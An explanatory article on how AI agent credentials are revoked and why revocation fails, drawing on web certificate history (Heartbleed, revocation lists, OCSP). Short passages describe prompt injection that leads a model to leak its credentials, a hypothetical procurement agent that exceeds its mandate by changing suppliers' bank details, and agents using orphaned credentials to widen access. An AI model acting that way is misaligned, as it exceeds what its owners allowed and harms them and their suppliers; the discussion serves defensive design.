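# How AI agent credentials are revoked, and how revocation fails

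## What it means to revoke an agent's credential

In computer security, revoking a credential means making it invalid before its expiry date. A credential is a piece of data that a person or program presents to prove its identity or permissions, such as a certificate, token, key or signed statement. A bank can similarly cancel a lost payment card before it expires, and a shop's terminal normally checks with the bank before accepting a card. Many services that accept software credentials check only the signature and expiry date, without contacting the issuer, so they can still accept a credential after it has been revoked.

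An AI agent runs a large language model in a loop until a task ends. The model proposes a step, the software around it carries out the step with an outside tool, and the result goes back to the model. Like any other program, the agent needs a credential to prove its identity to each tool, whether that is a database, an email account or a shop's ordering system. If someone steals the credential, or the agent starts doing things its owner never wanted, the credential has to stop working early.

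### Issuer, holder and verifier

A furniture maker might use an AI agent for purchasing. The agent reads requests from the workshop, compares prices for timber and screws, places orders and books deliveries. Three outside services accept its credential: a supplier marketplace, a freight carrier and a payment company. The credential is a token that the furniture maker's own identity server created and signed at ten o'clock, and it expires at eleven.

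The identity server is the issuer, the party that creates and signs the credential and can declare it invalid. The agent is the holder. The marketplace, the carrier and the payment company are verifiers, which receive the token with each call and accept or refuse it. The furniture maker can change its own records in a second, but the verifiers belong to other firms, which see the change only if somebody has built a way for them to do so.

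Although the agent is called the credential's holder, its language model must have no access to the credential, according to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a draft of best practices for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The software around the model should attach credentials to outgoing calls. Otherwise an attacker could use prompt injection, planting text in a web page or an email that leads the model to disclose the credentials.

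Real deployments can also involve more than one token and one issuer. An outside service often trusts only its own issuer, so the agent trades the company's token for a local one, and the company must notify that second issuer when it revokes the agent's access. A tighter design would use a separate token for each service.

### The credentials agents carry

A certificate is a signed file that ties a name to a public key. The agent shows the file and proves that it has the matching private key, which it never sends. Under OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service on someone's behalf, the agent receives a short-lived access token to send with each request. It often also gets a longer-lived refresh token, which it sends only to the issuer to get the next access token. An API key is a fixed string that a service gives to a customer, commonly with no expiry date.

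A verifiable credential is a signed statement that the holder keeps and shows to any verifier, like a paper licence. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes a use for these credentials in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, where a user signs one statement of what a purchasing agent should look for and another for the particular basket it found. Verifiable credentials often carry those signatures.

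These kinds differ in what a thief can do with a copy. A bearer token works for whoever holds it. A key-bound credential works only together with a private key. The agent signs something fresh for each connection or request, and the verifier checks that signature against the key named in the credential. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that API keys and bearer tokens prove nothing about who is presenting them. People also leave both in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies a key-bound token from a log can't use it, but one who takes over the machine and its private key can. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse that September.

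### Five ways to stop a credential

Engineers have five basic approaches, and most real systems mix them.

- The issuer lets the credential expire and declines to replace it.
- The issuer publishes a list of revoked credentials, which verifiers download (a mass key leak in 2014 put this method under severe strain).
- The verifier asks the issuer about the one credential it has just received.
- The issuer pushes a notice to every verifier that has signed up for notices.
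- The system requires a regular sign of life, a heartbeat, and verifiers refuse the credential once the heartbeat stops.

Expiry is the fallback for firms that have none of the other four. IDPro, an association of identity-management professionals, recommends real-time revocation and, for organisations without it, stresses choosing the right token lifetime.

The approaches also differ in what happens when a verifier receives no information. It keeps accepting the credential if revocation relies on a published list or a pushed notice, but refuses it if revocation relies on expiry or a heartbeat. A verifier that asks the issuer may get no answer because the issuer's server is down or an attacker on the network blocks the request. It can then fail open, which means accepting the credential anyway (browser engineers call this soft-fail), or fail closed, which means refusing it.

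If the freight carrier fails open, a thief who can block its checks with the furniture maker can keep booking lorries with a revoked token. If the carrier fails closed, a ten-minute outage at the furniture maker's identity server also stops every honest booking. A firm may sensibly fail closed on a bank transfer and fail open on a price query.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the moment a credential should stop working and the moment the last verifier refuses it. Four delays add up to it, and expiry caps the total:

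$$W = \min(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{distribute}} + t_{\text{cache}},\ t_{\text{left}})$$

Here $t_{\text{left}}$ is the time the credential had left before it expired when things went wrong. Detection is the time until somebody notices. Decision is the time from then until somebody with the authority to revoke the credential does so. Distribution is the time the new status takes to become available to verifiers, and cache delay is the time a verifier keeps relying on an old stored answer.

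Suppose the three services check the token with the furniture maker's issuer. The marketplace checks on every call, the carrier stores each result for five minutes, and the payment company stores it for ten. The times in this example are invented but plausible.

| Time | Event | Delay | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | A thief copies the token from a log file | | |
| 10:17 | Monitoring flags orders to an unfamiliar address | detection | 12 |
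| 10:25 | An engineer confirms the theft and revokes the token | decision | 8 |
| 10:26 | The issuer's status service starts answering "revoked" | distribution | 1 |
| 10:36 | The payment company drops its last stored "valid" | cache | 10 |

The delays add up to 31 minutes, less than the 55 minutes left on the token, so the thief can use it for 31 minutes. At one call a second, that allows up to 1,860 calls. If monitoring had taken 40 minutes, the total would have been 59 minutes, and the token would have expired first, at eleven.

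Twenty of the 31 minutes were spent noticing the theft and deciding what to do, and no revocation protocol can shorten that part. If the carrier and the payment company checked every call with the issuer, as the marketplace does, the window would still be 21 minutes. The access token's expiry at eleven limits the thief's access only if the thief didn't also copy the refresh token, which can be used to fetch new access tokens until the issuer cancels it. An API key without an expiry date has no such limit. A verifier that fails open during a long outage can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

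### A stolen key and a misbehaving agent

Two quite different events lead a company to revoke, and remedies for one can be useless for the other.

In the first case, an outsider has stolen the key or token. The company cannot switch off the thief's computer, so it relies on verifiers to refuse the credential. The legitimate agent uses the same credential, so the company must issue it a new one as well as revoke the old one. Replacing the private key, known as key rotation, gives the agent a new credential, but the old one keeps working until somebody revokes it or it expires.

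The second case involves no theft. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement assistant that a hurried team puts on an existing service account, a login meant for software, with broad purchasing permissions. The assistant runs unattended, awards contracts without competition, renews others at outdated prices, and changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". Auditors notice two weeks later.

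Bradshaw's assistant had long-lived credentials, but one-hour tokens would have done little to protect its owner. Over two weeks, the agent would have used 336 tokens in a row, each properly issued. Key-binding would not have helped either, since the agent has its own private key and would pass every check. Rotation would have given the same agent a new key.

In this case, the company controls the machine. It can stop the process, block the calls at a gateway (a service between agents and their tools that allows or denies each call), or refuse the next renewal. Short credential lifetimes start to help once the issuer really checks the agent at renewal. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the issuer look at signals about the agent's software, surroundings and operating state each time before it issues or renews a credential.

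Even then, revoking a credential also blocks the agent's legitimate actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check at each tool call whether the right person has authorized that particular action, whatever credential the agent holds. The furniture maker could then refuse changes to bank details and still let the agent buy screws.

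Revoking a misbehaving agent's own token does not disable any other credentials it has found. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, which no current user or system owns, and use them to widen its access.

Orders placed during the window may still bind the company. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper from November 2026, sets out the common-law rule that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not its ostensible authority, which is the authority a third party may reasonably rely on. A company that has presented the agent as authorised stays bound to a supplier who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. So in the marketplace example, the legal exposure lasts until the notice arrives, whatever the issuer's records show.

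### What changes when the holder is an agent

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, says that conventional identity management assumes long-lived human accounts. Agents are short-lived and may act for many users at once. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) describes, from a practitioner's perspective, a system that starts a new agent instance for every click or scheduled trigger, thousands a day. Each instance runs for minutes and the credential lasts fifteen minutes, so the credential can remain valid after the instance is stopped. Because all the instances share one credential, revoking it also stops the healthy ones. This gives engineers a reason to hesitate, which lengthens the decision delay. The Coalition for Secure AI would give each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to facts such as a signature over its current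 code and model.

Agents also start other agents and pass them part of their authority, so that revoking one credential may leave its descendants at work.

Agents also act quickly. South describes an advertising agent that turns a single instruction to reallocate a budget into hundreds of calls within seconds, pausing campaigns and moving funds. At that speed, even a one-minute window is long, and 31 minutes is very long. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows as well as its lifetime. A limit of 200 calls would have cut the thief's 1,860 by almost nine tenths. But if the marketplace, the carrier and the payment company each keep their own count, the thief gets 600 calls. To enforce a total limit of 200, all three must consult a shared counter, which brings back the online check that many designs try to avoid.

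Sometimes it is unclear who should revoke an agent's access, or what they should revoke. South notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, has relied on open registration, under which any client can obtain credentials with no link to an accountable party. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, reports that a group concerned with non-human identities has proposed an authoritative registry and an owner of record for every credential issued. When people give an agent their own password, the agent has no credential of its own to revoke, and the user has to change the password everywhere.

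### What "unsolved" means

Since late 2025, several bodies have described revocation for agents as an open problem, though they mean different things by it. South, writing for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, calls it "largely unsolved". Part of the problem is old, since an ordinary bearer token can be hard to revoke. The newer part comes from token formats that let an agent make a copy with narrower permissions for another agent without contacting the issuer. If the user withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation to the copies. South also separates revocation from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity itself. South calls an agent that has lost its token but kept its registration and trust relationships a dormant threat.

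In a March 2026 reply to a NIST consultation, the OpenID Foundation (2026) classed weak revocation paths, improvised allowlists and manual key registration as failures of "trust governance" rather than of token formats or encryption. If that is right, a better token will not fix the problem, because firms lack an agreement on who notifies whom of a revocation.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty with decentralised identity schemes. An issuer in these schemes has no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has become invalid. The usual substitute is to make credentials expire quickly, but this suits long-running agents badly. They argue more broadly that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents work in an environment it shares with others. The furniture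 maker is in this position because it can block its agent at its own gateway but cannot make the payment company do anything.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is weaker evidence. It lists issuing, updating and revoking agents' keys among its questions for the public, which shows little more than that the agency wanted advice on them.

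Kasselman and colleagues are more optimistic and think existing standards cover most of what is needed, with short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation and pushed notices for urgent cases. An IETF working group has since adopted their draft and continues it under a new name. The draft lets any service subscribe to the notices but does not require it to. A service that receives a notice must act on it "without undue delay", but the draft sets no time limit. If a payment company doesn't subscribe and checks only a token's signature and expiry time, the stolen token works there until it expires at eleven.

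## Heartbleed, 2014: certificate revocation lists after a mass key leak

A verifier that checks a credential's signature and expiry date can also check whether it has been revoked, by downloading a list of everything the issuer has revoked. Web browsers were the first verifiers to try this on a very large scale. When a browser opens a secure website, the site is the holder, the browser is the verifier, and the issuer is a certificate authority, an organisation that issues the certificates websites use to prove control of a name and key. In April 2014 a bug called Heartbleed put the private keys of a large share of the web's servers at risk, and the owners of hundreds of thousands of certificates had reason to revoke them in the same week. Researchers measured how many did. The figures in this section date from 2012 to 2015, and many are out of date because of later changes, such as the 2025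 switch-off of online status checks (OCSP) and Firefox's list of every revoked certificate.

### How a revocation list works

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file that lists the certificates an authority has revoked. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the IETF standard for certificates, defines its format.

1. The authority gives each certificate a serial number and writes into it the web address of the list that would name it after a revocation.
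2. The owner asks the authority to revoke the certificate. The authority adds an entry with the serial number, the time of revocation and, optionally, a reason such as "key compromise" or "superseded".
3. The authority adds the time of issue and the time by which it will publish the next list, then signs the whole file. Anyone who removes an entry breaks the signature.
4. A browser that receives the certificate reads the address, downloads the list, checks the signature and looks for the serial number.
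5. The browser stores the list and can reuse it until the next one is due.

An entry stays on the list until the certificate expires, so authorities that issue certificates valid for several years accumulate long lists. The standard also allows a "delta" list, which holds only the changes since an earlier full list, but it doesn't require browsers to support one.

Storing the list saves bandwidth but delays the browser's detection of new revocations. If a browser downloads a list at nine in the morning and the next is due at nine the following day, it can keep accepting a certificate revoked at ten for 23 hours. The authority may publish a new list early, but the browser need not check for it before then. Mutton (2014) reported in *Certificate revocation* that industry rules then let browsers keep a list for up to ten days.

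### What Heartbleed exposed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many web servers use. The library supported a test message called a heartbeat, which is unrelated to the heartbeats some systems use for revocation. One side sends a short string and its length, and the other sends the string back to show that the connection still works. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the actual string. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as 65,535, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory. The attacker couldn't choose which memory came back, but could repeat the request as often as necessary. OpenSSL didn't log heartbeats, so its logs would not show the owner that an attack had happened.

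The server's private key was in that memory. Cloudflare, which runs web infrastructure for other companies, at first thought that extracting a key from its type of server would be extremely hard. It set up a vulnerable test site and invited people to try. Cloudflare's *Certificate Revocation and Heartbleed* (2014) reports that several people got the key and that one of them proved it by impersonating the site. According to Netcraft's *revoke the time is nigh*, more than 500,000 certificates urgently needed to be replaced and revoked.

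Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for two years when it became public on 7 April 2014. Nobody could rule out that private keys had been stolen, so every owner of an affected server had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

### What site owners did

For *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked the certificates of the million most popular websites through 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet, from October 2013 to the end of April 2014. To identify servers that had been vulnerable, including any since fixed, they checked whether each server supported heartbeats in the particular way that OpenSSL did. This test identified 98.1% of the 8,651 servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable just after Heartbleed was announced.

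The study identified 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. About a tenth were still on unpatched servers, even though updating the software was the most publicized step.

More time would probably not have helped much. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates that remained unrevoked $x$ days after the announcement:

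$$0.830 + 0.179\,e^{-0.073x}$$

The second term halves about every nine and a half days, and the curve flattens at 83%. Three weeks of data can't show what happened over the following years. But by 28 April the number of sites revoking each day had fallen nearly to its level before Heartbleed, and most of the owners who were going to react had already done so.

Revocations also dropped on each of the three weekends after the announcement. The certificate authorities' software wasn't the cause, since 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them. Someone had to request each revocation, and staff at the authority may have had to enter it. The data couldn't show whether fewer people made requests on weekends or fewer staff were there to enter them.

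The researchers also put the question to a few system administrators, but got only seven replies, too few to generalize from. Most had patched quickly. Some thought their data wasn't sensitive enough to justify a new certificate. Others saw no need for one because they had patched soon after the announcement, although attackers could have used the bug for two years before that. In the furniture maker's example, an engineer decided to revoke the purchasing agent's token within eight minutes, whereas nobody had decided to revoke most of the Heartbleed certificates after three weeks.

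### Why a new key does not stop the thief

Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% of the certificate replacements made because of Heartbleed, the owner never revoked the old certificate. The researchers couldn't explain why.

Suppose a thief copies an online shop's key on 8 April, and the shop installs a new key and certificate on 10 April without revoking the old certificate. The old certificate is still signed by the authority and has not expired. The thief intercepts a customer's connection, perhaps through a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, presents the old certificate and proves possession of the old key, and the customer's browser accepts it. An authority can have several valid certificates for one name, and a new one does not cancel the old one. About a fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked had at least two years left before they expired, and some were valid until 2020.

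A smaller group made a different mistake and requested a new certificate for the same key. Zhang and colleagues counted 912 of these, or 4.1% of the Heartbleed replacements. The practice was far more common in ordinary times, at up to 53% of all replacements, partly because administrators sent the certificate authority the same request file as before, which contains the public key. Revoking the old certificate doesn't help in this case, because a website sends its certificate to every visitor, so the thief can collect the new one and use it with the stolen key.

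| What the owner did after patching | Can the thief use the old certificate? | Can the thief use the new certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Yes, until it expires | There is none |
| New certificate, same key, no revocation | Yes, until it expires | Yes |
| New certificate, same key, old one revoked | Only where the browser doesn't check | Yes |
| New certificate, new key, no revocation | Yes, until it expires | No |
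| New certificate, new key, old one revoked | Only where the browser doesn't check | No |

An agent has the same problem if its platform rotates its key every hour but each certificate is valid for a year and nobody revokes the old ones.

### What the lists cost

Cloudflare was among the first to see how much revocation on this scale costs. It replaced and revoked all the certificates it managed for its customers, which it later put at more than 100,000. GlobalSign had issued most of them, and Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that GlobalSign's revocation list grew from about 22 KB to 4.7 MB within days. Any program checking a single GlobalSign certificate against the list now had to download the whole file, which added about 40 gigabits per second of traffic to the internet. At $10 a month for each megabit per second, that came to $400,000 a month. Cloudflare gave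 this cost as its reason for not revoking everything on the first day. It sells this kind of capacity and ended its post with an offer to help other authorities, so it had an interest in a large number, but the multiplication is easy to check.

In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) used 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015 to find about 5.1 million valid website certificates. They downloaded all 2,800 revocation lists those certificates pointed to, once a day for six months. The share of unexpired certificates that owners had revoked rose from a little over 1% before Heartbleed to above 8% by March 2015.

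Each entry in a certificate revocation list took 38 bytes on average. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but these covered very few certificates. A browser checking the median certificate had to download a 51 KB list. The largest list, one of Apple's, had over 2.6 million entries and took up 76 MB.

Authorities could have kept their revocation lists small by splitting them. GoDaddy split its list the most, into 322, but its average certificate still pointed to a list of more than a megabyte. If each certificate had its own list, downloading that list would amount to asking the authority about that one certificate, which is how OCSP works.

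### What browsers checked

Liu and colleagues then tested whether browsers used any of this revocation information. They created their own certificate authority, made the browsers trust it, and ran 244 test cases on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. In some cases the authority had revoked the website's certificate, in others it had revoked a certificate higher up the chain, and in others the server with the status information didn't answer.

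No browser that Liu and colleagues tested, with its default settings, checked every certificate for revocation and also refused those whose status it couldn't learn. Internet Explorer came closest, and version 11 was the only browser to refuse a website's own certificate outright when its status was unavailable. Firefox downloaded no revocation lists at all. None of the mobile browsers (Safari on the iPhone, Chrome and the built-in browser on Android, and Internet Explorer on Windows Phone) checked for revocation. Liu and colleagues took this to be a deliberate choice to save users' bandwidth.

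Two years before Heartbleed, Chrome engineer Adam Langley announced a change to the browser's revocation checks in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his personal blog, ImperialViolet. For most certificates, Chrome would stop asking the certificate authorities whether they had been revoked. Google would instead collect the authorities' revocation lists, pick out the important revocations, and send them to every copy of Chrome through the browser's update system, in a list called the CRLSet.

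Liu and colleagues found 11,461,935 revoked certificates on the public lists, but only 41,105 of them (0.35%) ever appeared in Chrome's list, the CRLSet. That figure is a little unfair, since Google never meant the set to be complete and many revocations are for routine administrative reasons. But even among the thousand most popular websites, the CRLSet included only 41 of 392 revoked certificates. For the certificate authority lists that Google did cover, 60% of revocations reached the CRLSet within a day.

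The rules for CRLSet, Chrome's built-in list of revoked certificates, were poorly suited to a mass key leak. Google capped the file at 250 KB and dropped any certificate authority's list that had too many entries, as a list would after an event like Heartbleed. Cloudflare's *heartbleed revisited*, published seven years later, reports that blocking the company's revoked certificates in Chrome required a patch to the browser's source code.

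Three weeks after Heartbleed, in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley estimated how much data Google would have to send each Chrome user to cover every revoked certificate. A quick search found 4.2 million revocations, which would have taken 39 MB in Chrome's format. Langley expected the number to double twice in five years as more sites adopted encryption. Effective revocation would also create more demand for it. Langley believed Symantec had experimented with selling five-year certificates one year at a time and revoking those of customers who didn't renew. Allowing one more doubling for such uses gave about 35 million revocations, or 300 MB for every user, including those on phones.

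Liu and colleagues had a cheaper idea. A Bloom filter is a compact table that never misses an item on the list but sometimes flags one that isn't on it. A browser would accept any certificate that the filter didn't flag, and download the authority's full list only to settle the doubtful cases. To hold $n$ revocations with a false alarm rate of $p$, the filter needs

$$m = -\frac{n \ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

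bits, or about 9.6 bits for each revocation if $p$ is 1%. A filter no bigger than Chrome's file could have held about ten times as many revocations, and one of 2 MB could have held 1.7 million. By the same formula, all 11.5 million would have fitted into about 14 MB. So the size of the lists was a real obstacle in 2014, but Langley's estimate overstated it. Langley had in fact mentioned such structures in the same post, with worries about false alarms and slow storage on phones.

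### Why nobody moved first

Liu and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem. Website owners say they needn't revoke certificates because browsers rarely check for revocation, and browser makers say they needn't check because owners rarely revoke. The measurements supported both arguments, since owners had not revoked 87% of vulnerable certificates and phones would have ignored a revocation.

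Revocation kept failing because it burdened the parties who had to carry it out. The certificate authority paid for the traffic. The certificate owner had to do the work and sometimes pay a fee. StartCom, for example, issued certificates for free but charged $24.90 to revoke one. The browser maker had to accept slower pages and annoyed users. A bank's customers stood to lose if someone impersonated the bank, but they had no say in these decisions.

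Dave Levin, one of the researchers, hoped that designers of other systems would plan for what administrators are likely to do, according to University of Maryland's *Researchers Find Vulnerabilities in Use of Certificates for Web Security* (2015). Agent systems could easily repeat the pattern, because a payment company has little reason to support revocation notices while few issuers send them, and an issuer gains little by sending notices that hardly any payment company reads.

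### The argument over failing open

When browsers couldn't learn a certificate's status, nearly all of them failed open and accepted it. Langley defended this choice soon after Heartbleed in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Hotel and airport Wi-Fi often shows a secure login page while blocking everything else, including the authority's server, so a browser that failed closed and rejected the certificate could never get past the login. Authorities' servers also sometimes go down, and if browsers failed closed, every site that depends on them would become unreachable. Attackers could then block access to a large part of the web by flooding one authority with traffic. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* reports that browser makers also feared users would leave the first browser to fail closed for a less strict one.

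Langley conceded that failing open made the checks useless. To exploit a stolen website key, an attacker must already be able to intercept the victim's traffic, and such an attacker can usually block the status check too. In the 2012 post, Langley compared these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even when there was no attack, the checks slowed browsing, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, and they showed the authority which sites people visited. A pushed list is harder to defeat because the attacker has to block the browser's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not only during the attack.

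Gibson Research Corporation, a small security firm that campaigned against Chrome's policy, argued in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* that a check that fails open still stops some attackers, because not all of them are positioned on the network to block it. Mutton pointed out that a revocation list downloaded earlier on a safe network still protects the user on a hostile one. That is right in principle, but Langley replied that few browsers had such lists stored, because they usually checked certificates one at a time.

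Liu and colleagues argued that browsers should fail closed, so that users would learn that something might be wrong and certificate authorities with unreliable servers would hear from angry customers. They thought the fear of outages was exaggerated, because revocation lists and signed status answers are static files that can be copied to servers all over the world. This is a good reply to the worry about flooding attacks, but it doesn't help with hotel login pages, where the network blocks the copies too, or with the risk that the first browser maker to fail closed will lose its users.

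Langley's case against checks that fail open seems right for browsers, but it depends on the attacker controlling the victim's network connection. Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents. Somebody who emails a malicious program usually has no control over the recipient's network, so a status check would normally get through and is worth making even if it fails open. A stolen agent token is much closer to that case. The thief can call the payment company from anywhere and has no control over the connection between the payment company and the furniture maker's identity server. To stop the check, the thief would have to break into a network or knock the identity server offline. The payment company's servers also don't connect through hotel Wi-Fi, which removes one of the main reasons not to fail closed. Outages are still a danger, and the danger grows with the number of services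 that depend on the same issuer.

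## OCSP, switched off in 2025, and Firefox's list of every revoked certificate

A verifier can avoid downloading long revocation lists by asking the issuer about one credential at a time, as the marketplace does with the furniture maker's token. For about 25 years, some web browsers did this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit and the largest certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025 and went back to publishing only lists. By then, Firefox was checking website certificates against a compressed copy of all the authorities' lists, small enough to send to every user.

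### A query and its reply

A website's certificate contains the web address of the authority's OCSP server, called a responder. The browser sends the responder the certificate's serial number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the authority's name and key. The responder returns a signed reply that gives the certificate's status ("good", "revoked" or "unknown"), the time of that status, and usually how long the browser may reuse the reply.

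*Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reproduces an OCSP reply about a certificate that Let's Encrypt revoked on 8 March 2022. Let's Encrypt signed the reply on 13 March, and a browser could reuse it until 20 March. If "good" replies lasted as long, a browser that stored one an hour before a revocation could accept the certificate for almost seven more days, about the same delay as with a downloaded revocation list. Some authorities allowed much longer. In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), Chung, Lok and colleagues found 11 responders whose replies lasted over a month, and one set of replies that lasted 1,251 days.

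A "good" reply means only that the authority has not revoked a certificate with that serial number, and the authority may never have issued one.

Chung and colleagues also compared OCSP replies with the authorities' revocation lists, using about 728,000 unexpired certificates that appeared on the lists. The two sources disagreed for seven of 1,193 lists. Five responders answered "good" for at least one revoked certificate, and one GlobalSign responder answered "unknown" for all 5,375 certificates the team checked from one list. Two authorities said they kept separate databases for the list and the responder. An agent platform that records a revocation in two places can easily end up with the same kind of mismatch.

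### What the online check cost

Browsers usually sent OCSP queries unencrypted, so an attacker on the network could easily recognise and block them. The certificate authority and anyone who could read the traffic could also see which sites people were visiting.

The responder also had to work whenever anybody opened a website. Chung and colleagues queried 536 responders every hour from six places around the world, between late April and early September 2018. Two never answered, and 211 had an outage, typically of a few hours, in at least one of the six places. On 25 April, the responders of the certificate authority Comodo were unreachable from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul for two hours, so browsers there could not get a status for about 163,000 of the million most popular websites. Until the end of August, a browser in São Paulo could not use OCSP to check whether the certificate of Wells Fargo,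 one of the largest US banks, had been revoked.

The team still thought responders were reliable enough for a stricter system, because a typical reply was valid for a week and a stored copy could cover an outage of a few hours. Akamai, which keeps copies of web content close to users, logged no failed queries over 60 hours, though it contacted only about 20 responders.

Macs use OCSP to ask Apple whether it has revoked the certificate of the developer who signed a program. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, Apple's OCSP responder failed for several hours and people couldn't open their apps, according to Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021).

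Apple had designed the check to fail open, so an outage shouldn't have mattered. But according to *What Happened to My Mac?*, by the security company SentinelOne, the responder was online but very slow, so Macs connected to it and kept waiting for an answer. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) collects messages in which developers describe apps that hung only while the Mac was connected to the internet. One developer, Jeff Johnson, traced the problem to the OCSP connection and fixed it by blocking that connection.

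A verifier that fails open therefore needs a time limit. If the freight carrier waits indefinitely for the furniture maker's slow identity server, bookings stop just as they would if it failed closed. Even with a limit, the delays add up. According to slides on the blog Insufficient Coffee (2022), 10% of Firefox's checks timed out.

The Apple outage also drew attention to privacy. EFF, a digital-rights group, noted that each query contained a hash of the developer's certificate, so anyone watching the network could learn whose software a person was opening. SentinelOne replied that many developers sign all their apps with one certificate, so the query doesn't reveal which app was opened. Four days after the outage, Apple promised an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failure and a way to opt out. Nine months later, Eclectic Light Company found no sign of the encryption or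 the opt-out. It noted that encryption is hard here because the encrypted connection would rely on a certificate that itself needs checking.

### Stapling and Must-Staple

With OCSP stapling, a website's server periodically fetches the authority's signed reply about its own certificate and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. The server can't alter the reply without invalidating the signature. The browser doesn't have to query the authority, so the authority no longer learns who visits the site, and one reply can serve thousands of visitors.

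Stapling alone doesn't stop someone with a stolen key, who can run their own server and leave out the stapled OCSP reply. The browser must then query the certificate authority or go without an answer, and the thief can block the query. APNIC asks why a server that knows its certificate has been revoked would send a reply saying so instead of ending the connection. An honest server has little reason to, so a browser should treat a missing reply as a warning sign.

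In 2015 engineers standardised a remedy, Must-Staple. A website's owner asks the authority to write a marker into the certificate, and any browser that supports the marker must refuse the certificate unless an unexpired reply comes with it. A thief can't remove the marker, because the authority's signature covers it, but can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and use it until it expires. If replies last a week, Must-Staple limits the exposure to a week at most, much as a one-week certificate would, instead of the certificate's remaining life.

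Hardly anyone used Must-Staple. Chung and colleagues found that in 2018 about 35% of popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP stapled replies, but only 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates had the Must-Staple marker. Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of those. The researchers set up a website that had such a certificate but sent no stapled reply, and visited it with every major browser. Only Firefox, on desktop and Android, refused the connection. The others accepted the certificate without sending an OCSP query of their own.

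The web servers weren't ready either. The researchers tested Apache and Nginx, two of the most popular, and neither fetched an OCSP reply before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait. Nginx sent the certificate without a reply, so Firefox would refuse to connect. When the responder failed, Apache also threw away a stored reply that was still valid. A site owner who chose Must-Staple risked making the site unreachable and protected only visitors using Firefox.

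In *Feature request*, a discussion among developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, one participant said Must-Staple wasn't on the roadmap because experience and user metrics showed it wasn't ready. Another asked whether those metrics were public. Like revocation after Heartbleed, Must-Staple helped nobody until certificate authorities, browser makers and server developers had all done their part.

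### Why Let's Encrypt switched it off

Until 2023, industry rules required public certificate authorities to run OCSP. Then the CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers set the rules for certificates, voted to make it optional. Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service* followed in July 2024, and Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set the dates that December:

- On 30 January 2025 it began refusing requests for Must-Staple certificates from accounts that had never had one.
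- On 7 May it refused all such requests and stopped writing OCSP addresses into new certificates, having already added the addresses of its revocation lists.
- On 6 August it turned off the responders. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so every certificate with an OCSP address had expired by then.

Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason. It didn't keep records of who was visiting which site, but it could have kept them by accident, or a government could have forced it to collect them. The other reason was the work of running the service. At its peak in early 2025, the service received about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second, according to Aas in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Akamai, which had donated its service for ten years, answered most of them from stored copies, and about 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers.

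An issuer that offers online checks for agents should expect the same kind of load, because the number of queries depends much more on how often agents use their credentials than on how many credentials the issuer creates. Stored copies reduce the load, but each one adds to the cache delay.

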